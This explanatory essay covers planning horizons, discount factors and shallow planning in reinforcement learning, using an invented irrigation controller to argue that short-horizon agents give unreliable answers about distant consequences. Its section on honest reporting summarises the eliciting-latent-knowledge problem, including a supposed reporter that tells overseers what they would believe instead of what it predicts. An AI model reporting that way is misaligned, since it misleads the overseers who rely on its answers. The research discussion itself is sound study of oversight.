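# Planning horizons, discounting and questions about consequences beyond them

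## The agent, its overseer and the argument about distant effects

A planning horizon is the stretch of the future that a decision-maker considers when choosing what to do. Discounting is more gradual. Later events still count, but each step of delay reduces their weight. Economists and control engineers use both ideas, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A program with a short horizon needs less computation, and its designers can find out quickly whether it is doing well.

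A controller with a planning horizon of a few days or months may be very good at its job, but a person may still want to ask it how its actions will have affected the world in fifteen years. Its answer may be worthless, even if the controller has no tendency to mislead.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment, and time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a single number called a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from a starting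 state to an end point, such as a game of chess, after which the environment resets.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu uses it broadly for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. For questions about the future, it is more useful to define the world model narrowly, as whatever in the agent predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Such a model need not be complete. Zhu gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures the properties that matter for weather forecasting and can leave out the rest.

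A world model predicts the next state, and applying it again to its own output predicts the state after that. A sequence of states computed this way is called a rollout. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any trajectory that results from following a policy from an initial state. In planning, however, the states are the model's predictions, and the agent has not yet experienced any of them.

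Many agents also have a value function, which estimates, as a single number, the total discounted reward expected from a state. A high value for a field on the first of June means that good rewards will probably follow, but it doesn't show which rewards or what events will lead to them. Some agents use only a value function or a policy and have no explicit world model.

The overseer is the person or institution that questions the agent and relies on its answers. The basic framework of states, actions and rewards does not include an overseer. An agent can collect reward for years without answering a question, so answering questions is an additional ability that somebody has to build or train.

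### An irrigation controller

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A controller decides each day how much to irrigate a wheat field. Its sensors measure soil moisture, air temperature, crop height and the salt in the soil. Its daily reward is the crop's growth that day. It learned in a simulator, where each episode lasted one 120-day growing season and began with clean soil.

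Irrigation water contains dissolved salt, and some of it stays in the soil after the plants take up the water. On this field, the water brings in 5 tonnes of salt per hectare a year and drainage removes 4.5, so half a tonne remains. Wheat fails once 7.5 tonnes per hectare have built up, which takes 7.5 / 0.5 = 15 years if the soil starts clean. The example treats the failure as sudden, so the crop grows as well as ever until then and the daily reward shows no sign of the buildup.

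The example includes a salt sensor because a controller without one would have no information about salt, whatever its planning horizon. This controller has the readings but may have no use for them.

The overseer, a farmer or perhaps a regional water authority, asks whether the field will still grow wheat in 15 years. The answer depends partly on what the controller does in the meantime, so the question needs the condition that watering continues as it does now, in which case the true answer is no.

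### Five lengths of time

An agent has more than one horizon, though people often speak as if it had only one. Even textbook usage varies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the horizon is the number of time steps in the whole decision problem, while Zhu uses the word both for the length of an episode and for the number of steps over which an agent plans. At least five lengths matter for questions about distant effects, and the controller has a different value for each.

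| Length of time | What it measures | The controller's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | Roughly how far ahead rewards still matter under discounting | 100 days |
| Planning depth | How many steps the planner simulates before it stops and estimates the rest | 7 days |
| Feedback horizon | The longest delay between an action and a training signal that depends on it | 120 days |
| Predictive horizon | How far ahead predictions stay accurate to a stated tolerance | 30 days, for soil moisture to within a tenth |
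| Question horizon | How far ahead the event lies that the overseer asks about | 15 years, or about 5,475 days |

The effective horizon is a property of the agent's objective. Designers set it by choosing the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 per day gives about 100 days.

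Planning depth is how far ahead the controller simulates when it computes a decision. Each morning it uses its world model to simulate the next 7 days under each of several possible watering schedules. For each schedule, it adds the predicted rewards for those days to the value function's estimate for the state at the end of the week. Then it carries out the first day of the schedule with the highest total and plans again the next morning. Engineers call this method model predictive control. The controller can have a planning depth of 7 days and an effective horizon of 100 days because the value function estimates the rewards that come after the first week.

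The length of a training episode sets the feedback horizon. Watering on the first morning of a season can affect growth on the last day, 120 days later. No later effect reaches the learning algorithm, because the episode is over and the next one begins with clean soil. If the designers raised the discount factor to 0.9999, the effective horizon would rise to 10,000 days, about 27 years, but the feedback horizon would stay at 120 days. The loss of the wheat would then formally count in the controller's objective, but no training episode would contain a failed crop.

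To find the predictive horizon, someone has to choose a quantity and a tolerance, then compare predictions with what happened. The controller's 30-day horizon is for soil moisture, which depends on the weather. Its horizon for crop height could be quite different. A model with the right yearly rates for salt would predict it accurately for decades, whereas a model that leaves salt out makes no prediction about it. The predictive horizon can also differ from the planning depth. This controller can predict moisture for a month but simulates only a week, which saves computing time.

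The overseer chooses the question horizon. The controller's design doesn't limit it, so the same person may ask about tomorrow's soil moisture and about the state of the field in 15 years.

### Why honest reporting looks cheap

Overseers question AI systems partly because the systems may have information that the overseers lack. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) imagine a "truth serum for AIs", a technique that reliably makes a language model's text truthful to the best of the model's knowledge. They think it would greatly benefit AI safety.

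The qualification about the model's own knowledge is important. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. Suppose the irrigation controller's world model wrongly predicts that all the salt will drain away. If the controller answers that the field will still grow wheat in 15 years, its answer is honest but false. Friedl and colleagues remark that truthfulness may be too much to ask, since an agent may not know everything about its environment, but that honesty is always attainable.

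There is also reason to think that honesty takes little extra work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows this most clearly. The paper gave its name to the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Some actions would lead to a thief tampering with the camera, so that the picture looks fine but the diamond is gone. To forecast correctly what the tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some form have worked out that the tampering takes place.

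An honest reporter can put the predictor's result into words. The reporter that worries Christiano and colleagues instead gives whatever answer a human would believe after watching the video, so it has to work through the human's reasoning as well as use the prediction. If the predictor works forward through time, the honest reporter can answer a question about time T using only the computations up to T. The other reporter needs the rest of the video too, because a later clue might change the human's mind. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing computation during training, in the hope that this will favor the honest reporter. They found ways the penalty could fail. For example, translating a very large model's predictions into human terms might itself take a lot of computation. Still, they start from the natural idea that the system already contains the answer and an honest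 reporter only has to look it up.

That saving exists only if the predictor has already reached time T in doing its own task. In the vault example it has, because it had to work through the moment in question to forecast the video. The irrigation controller's rollouts stop after 7 days, but the overseer's question concerns a day more than 5,000 days later.

Christiano and colleagues come close to this point in an appendix on using such answers to guide a powerful AI system. Their scheme asks the system conditional questions, such as how a person would reply next week if the system took one action now and another later. They are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask the system such questions. The only reason they give for thinking it plausible is that an agent that plans over long horizons has to consider such possibilities anyway, at least implicitly. That reason does not apply to an agent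 that does not plan over long horizons.

### The argument in four premises

A short effective horizon does not by itself show that an agent predicts the distant future badly. That conclusion needs further steps, because an agent's effective horizon and how far ahead it can predict well are different lengths of time. Below, "the horizon" means whichever limit makes the agent short-sighted, whether its effective horizon, planning depth or feedback horizon. The overseer asks about consequences beyond it.

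1. Errors about what lies beyond the horizon cost the agent little or nothing.
2. An agent does not learn accurately what costs it nothing to get wrong.
3. A question about what lies beyond the horizon therefore has no stored answer, and the agent can answer it only by simulating further.
4. The agent's training did not teach it to simulate that far well.

Conclusion: even a sincere answer about distant effects is unreliable.

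"Cost" in the first premise means lost reward. Suppose one controller's world model has the correct salt balance, and an otherwise identical controller's model has all the salt draining away. Over a season of 120 days, both water the field in the same way and get the same growth, so the second controller loses no reward through its mistake. The premise allows for "little" as well as "nothing" because discounting never reduces the weight of a late reward quite to zero, while the end of a training episode cuts off later rewards altogether.

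The second premise is that a learning algorithm corrects only the errors that show up in its training signal. Zhu has a related concept: an agent's internal summary of its observations is "control sufficient" if an agent that relies on it can do as well as one with the full record. For a controller whose task lasts one season, a summary without the salt reading is control sufficient. Training may still keep the reading, but the reward does not require it.

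In the third premise, a stored answer is one that the agent already represents and only needs to report. The controller's value function can't provide the answer, because it gives a single figure for expected growth, most of it within the next few months, and doesn't represent the state of the field in year 15. The only remaining option is to run the world model from day 7 to day 5,475, nearly 800 times as far as the controller ever runs it when planning.

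The fourth premise concerns the accuracy of that long run. Each step of a rollout starts from the previous step's output, so an error that hardly matters in a week can add up over years. If the controller's model has drainage at 4.6 tonnes a year instead of 4.5, the yearly gain in salt falls to 0.4 tonnes and the wheat lasts nearly 19 years, which changes the answer to the overseer's question from no to yes. In a single season the same error is at most a tenth of a tonne per hectare, and the growth scores the controller learned from would not reveal it.

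On this argument the controller has nothing to conceal, unlike in the more familiar worry that AI systems know something and hide it. Neither a perfect lie detector nor a truth serum of the kind that Wang and colleagues imagine would change its answer. An unreliable answer can still be true. The controller might well say that the wheat will fail, and be right, but the overseer would have no good reason to plan the next 15 years around that answer.

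## Discount factors and how much error about the future they tolerate

The argument's first premise is that errors about what lies beyond the horizon do the agent little or no harm. For discounting, we can test this premise with arithmetic, because the discount factor determines exactly how much each later reward counts.

### The weight of a late reward

An agent that discounts tries to maximize the sum

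r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the subscript gives the number of steps from now. The reward at step t therefore has the weight γ^t. If every reward is 1 and the rewards never end, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ), the figure that serves as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of such rewards is worth as much as 100 of them without discounting.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still have some weight, which shrinks the further away they are. For the irrigation controller, with γ = 0.99 per day, a reward 100 days away has a weight of 0.37. After a year the weight is 0.026, and after 15 years it is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴. With γ = 0.9999, a reward 15 years away has a weight of 0.58. Because the two discount factors differ by less than 0.01, it is easy to underestimate how differently they weight distant rewards.

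The time horizon set by a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. At 0.99 per step, the effective horizon is 100 days for a controller that decides daily, a little over four days for one that decides hourly, and a century for one that decides yearly. Keeping the 100-day horizon when switching from daily to hourly decisions requires raising γ to about 0.99958, the 24th root of 0.99.

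Economists avoid this confusion by quoting a yearly rate d, which corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 1/(1+d). Rates of 2 to 10% are common in models that plan national energy systems decades ahead, according to the review *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A discount factor of 0.9999 per day is equivalent to a rate of 3.7% a year, which is within that range, while 0.99 per day is equivalent to about 3,800% a year.

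### How large a mistake has to be before it matters

Suppose the controller compares two watering schedules, and the better one is worth m more in discounted reward. The controller is wrong about the reward that one of them will bring at step t, by an amount e. In the comparison this mistake counts for γ^t × e, so it can reverse the choice only if

e > m/γ^t.

As t grows, γ^t shrinks exponentially, so the error the controller can tolerate grows exponentially. In the table below, the unit of reward is a full day's growth of the wheat, and the assumed difference between the schedules is a hundredth of that (m = 0.01).

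| Delay | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Mistake needed to change the choice | Weight at γ = 0.9999 | Mistake needed to change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.37 | 0.027 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 1 year | 0.026 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| 5 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 920,000 | 0.83 | 0.012 |
| 15 years | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.58 | 0.017 |

Growth on any day is at most one full day's growth, so an error about a single day is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, even an error of 1 stops mattering after 458 days.

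The failure of the wheat is worse than one bad day, because the field loses its growth on every later day too. A loss of 1 per day that starts at step t and never ends has a total weight of γ^t/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times the weight of a single day's loss, but this only moves the cut-off from 458 days to about 917. A permanent loss that starts in 15 years weighs 1.3 × 10⁻²² of one day's growth. The value of a field that stays healthy forever is 100, and a standard 64-bit number of that size can change only in steps of about 10⁻¹⁴, so subtracting the loss would leave the controller's stored total unchanged.

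The choice of m has little effect on the cut-off. If the schedules differed by a hundred-millionth of a day's growth instead of a hundredth, the cut-off for a permanent loss would move to a little over six years. A tiny mistake about the distant future can decide between two schedules that are almost exactly tied, but the controller then loses at most the small difference between them.

At γ = 0.9999, the same permanent loss counts as about 5,800 days of growth out of a possible 10,000, so the first premise is false for that controller's objective.

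These weights are all measured from the day of the decision. The premise holds on the day the overseer asks about the field 15 years ahead, but the controller keeps running. One year before the wheat fails, even at γ = 0.99, the permanent loss weighs as much as about 2.6 days' growth, and the controller's lack of information about the effects of salt may then lead to harmful choices.

Similar reasoning shows how far a planner needs to look. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) gives a formula for a planner that accepts a total loss of ε. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step, it is enough to look ahead

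T = ln(2R / (ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

steps. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 990 days at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9999 it comes to about 145,000 days, or nearly 400 years.

### When later data stop affecting today's decision

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning in industry, ask how much of the future a firm has to know to decide what to do today. In *Forecast Horizons for Production Planning with Stochastic Demand*, Garcia and Smith (1997) define a forecast horizon as a planning horizon long enough that the best decision for the first period is the same as in a problem without end, regardless of changes in later demand. A firm that is wrong about demand beyond that point still makes the right decision today, though the error may affect its next one.

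Ruiz Manuel and colleagues use the related term "decision horizon" for the shortest horizon at which stopping the calculation does not distort the first decision.

Such a horizon doesn't exist for every problem. Bean and Smith (1984), in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, studied discounted problems in which the planner has finitely many options at each decision and costs eventually stay below some exponential curve. They proved that some finite-length version of the problem has the same first decision as an optimal plan for the endless problem. To prove that a planning horizon exists for almost all interest rates, they also had to assume that the optimal plan eventually settles into a repeating cycle. *Conditions for the existence of decision horizons for discounted problems* (1985) extended their conditions to problems that involve chance.

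In an example that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues adapt from Bean and Smith, a planner in 2010 chooses between two options. The cost of one rises steadily, and the cost of the other swings above and below it by a fixed amount. Which option is cheaper overall depends on the year in which the planner stops counting costs. Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing forever, so the decision horizon is infinite. At a discount rate of 3% a year, later swings count for less, and from about 2027 they are too small to change which option is cheaper, so the decision horizon is about 17 years.

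At 3% a year the effective horizon is about 34 years, twice the decision horizon in this example. For the controller at γ = 0.99, the permanent loss stopped mattering only after nine effective horizons. So 1/(1−γ) is at best a rough guide to how far ahead knowledge of the future is useful, because that also depends on how close the options are in value.

Stopping the calculation too early can distort the plan. A gas turbine is cheap to build but expensive to run. Near the end of the modeled period, it looks better than a wind farm because the calculation leaves out many of the years in which the wind farm would repay its cost. Modelers can reduce the distortion by extending the calculation past the year they care about. Of the 181 studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues could analyze in detail, only 15 reported doing so.

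In some problems, once the discount factor γ is high enough, an agent can keep the same policy even if its designers lengthen the horizon further. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) cites David Blackwell's 1962 result that there is a discount factor with an optimal policy that is also optimal for every larger discount factor.

### Poor models favor short horizons

In the calculations above, a short horizon makes ignorance affordable. Ignorance can also be the reason for a short horizon.

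Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and is used to measure how well the agent does. The guidance discount factor is used by the planner in its calculations. The planner does best with equal factors when its model is perfect, but when the model is estimated from limited data, it often does better with a guidance factor smaller than the evaluation factor.

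They proved a bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model. Writing γₑ for the evaluation factor and γ for the guidance factor, the loss is at most

R × [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n ).

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the data include each action in each state, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, depending on how the environment works.

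The bracket is the difference between two effective horizons and measures the loss from being short-sighted. It falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The square-root term, multiplied by the factor in front of it, measures the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. This loss shrinks with more data but grows with the square of the planner's effective horizon. N, the number of candidate policies, also grows with γ. At γ = 0 the planner simply takes the largest immediate reward, so there is only one candidate, barring ties. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates when γ is large enough, so there are more ways for model errors to lead the planner to a bad one.

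To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99. They estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions and tried guidance factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best guidance factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps when the true one was 100. They saw the same pattern when the planner had an accurate model but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

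Short horizons do relatively well on these random problems because each action leads to one of five states, chosen at random from the ten, so the effects of a decision fade within a few steps. A planner may lose far more by ignoring effects that accumulate, such as salt building up in a field. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study how the loss from a short horizon depends on the problem when the model is accurate, and identify features of the rewards and dynamics that limit it.

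In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with random problems and again found that intermediate discount factors did best. They also calculated the bound for such problems. With fewer than 50,000 samples per action and state, the best discount factor according to the bound is zero, although in practice larger factors helped with only a few dozen trajectories. The bound correctly implies that more data favors larger discount factors, but it greatly overstates how much data they require. They got similar benefits by making the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random, or by restricting it to simpler policies. A short horizon therefore seems to be just one way to stop a planner from exploiting the errors in its model.

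The best planning horizon gets longer as an agent's knowledge improves. Khetarpal and colleagues gave an agent a series of related tasks and let it carry over what it had learned about how the tasks worked. As that knowledge accumulated, the agent could plan further ahead with the same amount of new data per task. Conversely, *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports results that support the idea that shorter horizons may help especially when an agent sees only part of the state.

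Planning depth shows a similar pattern in recent learned world models. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and varied only the number of steps the planner simulated. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual 6, as prediction errors compounded. The best depth can also vary within a task, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it for each state, using a learned estimate of the model's error near that state.

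A planner may look only a short way ahead because later events don't matter to its decisions, or because it can't predict them. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) separates these two reasons. It simulates batteries that earn money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Like the irrigation controller, the battery controller uses model predictive control, here over a window of future prices.

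With perfect knowledge of future prices, profit rises as the planning window gets longer and then levels off. The effective planning horizon is the shortest window that reaches this plateau (a different quantity from 1/(1−γ)). With imperfect forecasts, profit typically peaks and then falls, because distant forecasts are too unreliable to help. The window at the peak is the optimal planning horizon, and the difference between the effective and optimal horizons is the "uncertainty gap". A lithium-ion battery that charges and empties quickly has a short effective planning horizon, since distant prices hardly affect what it should do now. Slower storage, such as hydrogen, needs a longer window and is more affected by bad forecasts. Greater forecast uncertainty shortened the optimal horizon for every type of battery. The price series were synthetic, but a comparison with real market data reproduced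 the main trends.

An overseer who knows only that a controller has a short horizon can't tell which reason applies. If the designers chose a small γ because the model was poor, raising γ will not give the overseer a better answer about year 15 and may only make the controller act on more of the model's errors.

### Discounting and the search for information

In the experiments with random problems, the planner did not control how much data it received. When an agent can choose whether to investigate, heavy discounting may lead it to learn less.

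In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) tested agents that could give up some reward to make imperfect observations of a hidden fact before making a final choice. In the Tiger task, the agent picks one of two options, and a wrong choice carries a penalty of 100. In Diagnosis, it runs tests to identify which of four conditions is present, and in Bandit it inspects four options to find the best one. A reward-only agent values observations only for the better final choice they allow, while an information-seeking agent also values the expected reduction in its uncertainty. Cooper and Velasquez ran 500 episodes for each combination of task, agent and discount factor.

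| Task and agent | Observations at γ = 1 | At 0.99 | At 0.95 | At 0.9 | Correct choices, γ = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, information-seeking | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.26 | 4.10 | 100.0%, 99.4% |
| Tiger, reward-only | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 2.75 | 99.6%, 99.0% |
| Diagnosis, information-seeking | 9.74 | 9.88 | 6.08 | 5.82 | 97.4%, 86.4% |
| Diagnosis, reward-only | 5.83 | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.88 | 89.6%, 88.0% |
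| Bandit, information-seeking | 5.22 | 4.95 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 86.2%, 59.2% |
| Bandit, reward-only | 3.49 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 2.11 | 70.0%, 64.0% |

Under heavy discounting, the information-seeking agent made 40% fewer observations in Diagnosis and 61% fewer in Bandit, and then made many more wrong choices. The reward-only agent investigated less in Tiger and Bandit but not in Diagnosis. The paper's main text describes performance as "robust" across these discount factors, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the appendix.

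Cooper and Velasquez think that discounting shortens the effective horizon to less than the number of observations an agent needs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps and the undiscounted agent made only about five inspections in Bandit. The delay caused by each inspection may explain more. Inspecting postpones the final reward by one step, which at γ = 0.95 reduces a reward of 10 by 0.5. The penalty for an inspection in Bandit is also 0.5, so discounting roughly doubles the reward lost per inspection. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the final reward by only 0.1.

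The hidden fact in these tasks never changes, and the agents know from the start how accurate their tests are. The experiment therefore shows that discounting can reduce investigation, but it doesn't measure what agents know about distant consequences. Still, the same calculation applies to investigations whose benefits come late. Suppose the irrigation controller could give up one day's growth to have someone drill into the soil and measure drainage, and the result would save the wheat from year 15 onward. At γ = 0.99, the benefit would be worth 1.3 × 10⁻²² of a day's growth, so the controller would never order the drilling. At γ = 0.9999, it would be worth thousands of days' growth.

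### The same model at any discount factor

A low weight on the future affects what an agent gains from knowing about it, but the agent may still know about it. Jiang and colleagues used the same estimated model at every guidance discount factor, γ. They built the model by counting how often each action led from one state to another, which does not depend on γ. A smaller γ changed only the policy that the planner computed from the model.

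The irrigation controller could be similar. If it learns its world model by comparing predicted with measured soil conditions, it has to predict salt readings, no matter how little weight its objective gives year 15. It might also learn about salt for some other reason, or its value function might reflect a few effects that occur after its rollouts end.

Suppose such a controller has learned the correct salt balance, and an engineer then lowers γ from 0.9999 to 0.99. The watering schedule may change, but the world model, run forward 5,475 days under the old schedule, will still predict that the wheat fails in year 15.

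## Planning by short rollouts and what the planner's model leaves out

A short planning depth leaves the weight of late rewards in the agent's objective unchanged, whereas a low discount factor reduces it. Whether errors about those rewards lower the agent's return depends on how its planner scores the state where it stops simulating.

### Scoring a plan that stops early

The irrigation controller scores each watering schedule by adding the predicted rewards to the value function's estimate for the final state. For a planner that simulates H steps and stops in the state s_H, with V as the value function, this total is

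r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) × r_(H−1) + γ^H × V(s_H).

The controller has H = 7 and γ = 0.99. At the start of a season in which the wheat grows at its full rate every day, the correct total is about 70 days' growth. The seven simulated days contribute 6.8 of this, and the value function contributes the other 63.3. Since γ⁷ is 0.93, an error e in the value function changes the total by 0.93e, and simulating the first week hardly reduces the error's effect.

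For this planner, the first premise is true of the world model but false of the value function. An error in the world model that becomes noticeable only after day 7 doesn't change any of the totals. But if the value function's estimates for the rest of the season are further off for some schedules than for others, the controller may pick a bad schedule and lose reward.

### The horizon effect

Early chess programs show what can go wrong at the cut-off. In the early 1970s, the best of them searched about five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). They scored the final positions with a fixed formula, based largely on the pieces each side had left. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described a weakness he called the horizon effect, in which the scoring formula and the rule for ending the search interact to produce unpredictable errors.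 In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he wrote that for such a program "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

In one of his examples, a program playing White searches three half-moves ahead while one of its bishops is in danger. If the bishop retreats, Black can trap it by advancing a pawn. The search finds this loss because it also checks for possible captures after the third half-move. It then finds another line in which White pushes a pawn that Black has to deal with, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats. After these three half-moves, Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the program scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop. But Black can still trap the bishop on the fourth half-move.

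On its next turn, the program finds that the bishop is still in danger and searches for another way to delay the loss, such as giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a position where they were well ahead became hopeless. To test their preferred line, some programs searched it two half-moves further. Berliner pointed out that this exposes only threats that take a single move, so extending the search doesn't remove the problem.

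The same weakness can make a program take a small gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can make two preparatory moves and then turn a pawn into a queen, and Black can't stop it. A search of three half-moves doesn't reach that far, so the program pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to get rid of it.

These programs searched only a short way ahead, but the result of the game still counted in full. They lost pieces and games because of errors about what came after the cut-off, so the first premise is false for them. The same errors would have affected their answers to questions. If someone had asked whether White's bishop would survive the chosen line, the search would have supported the answer yes, but the program chose that line because the bishop's loss fell just outside the search. An overseer who relies on a short rollout has a particular reason to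 worry, since the planner may have selected a plan because the rollout misses its harm.

### Long-run information in a single number

Unlike the fixed formulas in those chess programs, a learned value function can improve with experience. After each stretch of n steps, the learning algorithm compares the value it had given the first state with the sum of the rewards that followed and γⁿ times the value of the state reached at the end. If the two differ, it adjusts the value of the first state. When a loss occurs, the algorithm first lowers the values of states shortly before it, and further training lowers the values of still earlier states. A planner that simulates only a few steps can therefore avoid a loss hundreds of steps away.

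A value function can account for a later loss only if that loss occurs somewhere in training. The irrigation controller's 120-day episodes contain no failed crop, so its value function doesn't account for salt damage. If the designers retrain it on simulated runs that last decades, with a discount factor of 0.9999, it will learn to give salty soil a low value. The controller could then protect the field for decades while still simulating only 7 days at a time.

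Even then, you can't tell from the value what would go wrong. The table compares three fields that have almost the same value under an accurate value function. A field with full growth forever would have a value of 10,000 at γ = 0.9999 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

| Problem | What will happen | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Will wheat grow in 15 years? | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Full growth for 15 years, then none | 4,200 | No | 100 |
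| Pests | 42% of full growth every day | 4,200 | Yes, but poorly | 42 |
| Unreliable pump | Full growth until the pump fails for good, with a 4.9% chance each year | 4,200 | 47% chance | 99 |

The value is enough for choosing between these fields, because they are equally good at γ = 0.9999. It doesn't answer the overseer's question about the wheat in year 15, because the same value is compatible with three different answers. The overseer could learn a little more by changing the salt reading that goes into the value function. If the value falls, salt probably matters, though this doesn't show how or when it does damage. A second value function, with γ = 0.99, would separate the field with pests from the other two, but would barely distinguish salt from a bad pump.

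### How much lookahead good decisions require

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied how often agents can do well with little lookahead. They collected 155 tasks from Atari video games and other standard tests, each 10 to 200 steps long. The tasks were deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. For every state and action, they calculated the average total reward of an agent that takes that action and then acts at random until the end. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent that always picks the action with the highest average behaves optimally.

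This property was also a good predictor of whether ordinary reinforcement learning succeeds. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks with the property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

Some of the other tasks need a little planning. Laidlaw and colleagues analyzed an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are A actions to choose from, the task's effective horizon is the smallest value of

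k + log_A(m)

for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Despite the name, this measures how hard a task is to learn, and it is unrelated to the 1/(1−γ) steps that discounting gives. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2.

The effective horizon can remain short even if all rewards arrive at the end of an episode, because the random runs continue to the end and their averages include the late rewards. Shallow planning is therefore weak evidence that an agent will act short-sightedly. However, the agent learns from the averages only which action is better, so it could choose well for the long run without any record of the events that made one action's average higher.

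Laidlaw and colleagues also describe tasks in which a short lookahead is not enough. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task itself. Harm that builds up slowly can be difficult too, because their bound on the number of random runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the best action and the next best. Watering a tenth less on a single day would delay the failure of the wheat by about one day, out of a 15-year total of about 5,500 days' growth. The bound is then roughly 30 million runs for each action, before a further logarithmic factor. The bound may be pessimistic, and their experiments included nothing as long as the irrigation problem.

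### Models that plan equally well and disagree about the facts

A value function combines different futures into one number, discarding the details of what happens in each. A planner's world model can also omit those details. The planner uses the model only to compute total reward, so it makes the same choices with any two models that always produce the same totals, even if they predict different events.

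Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a calculation that planners repeat to work out values. It starts from a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The update then gives each state s a new number,

the expected value of r(s, a) + γ × v(s′),

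where the policy chooses the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose each step is a season, γ is 0.9, and the controller can water a healthy field lightly or heavily. Light watering produces 8 units of wheat and keeps the field healthy. Heavy watering produces 10 units this season but damages the field, which will then produce only 4 units a season whatever the controller does. The damage is salt in the soil in model A and a root disease in model B. A damaged field has a value of 4/(1−0.9) = 40, and a healthy one with light watering has a value of 8/(1−0.9) = 80.

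| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Result of heavy watering | Salty soil | Root disease |
| Total for heavy watering | 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 | 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 |
| Total for light watering | 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80 | 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80 |
| The planner's choice | Light watering | Light watering |
| Would heavy watering make the soil salty? | Yes | No |

If model A is correct, model B gives a false answer to the overseer's question, but a controller that used model B would lose no reward. Even if the controller tried heavy watering, the error wouldn't show up in its rewards, because the harvests would be exactly those that model B predicts.

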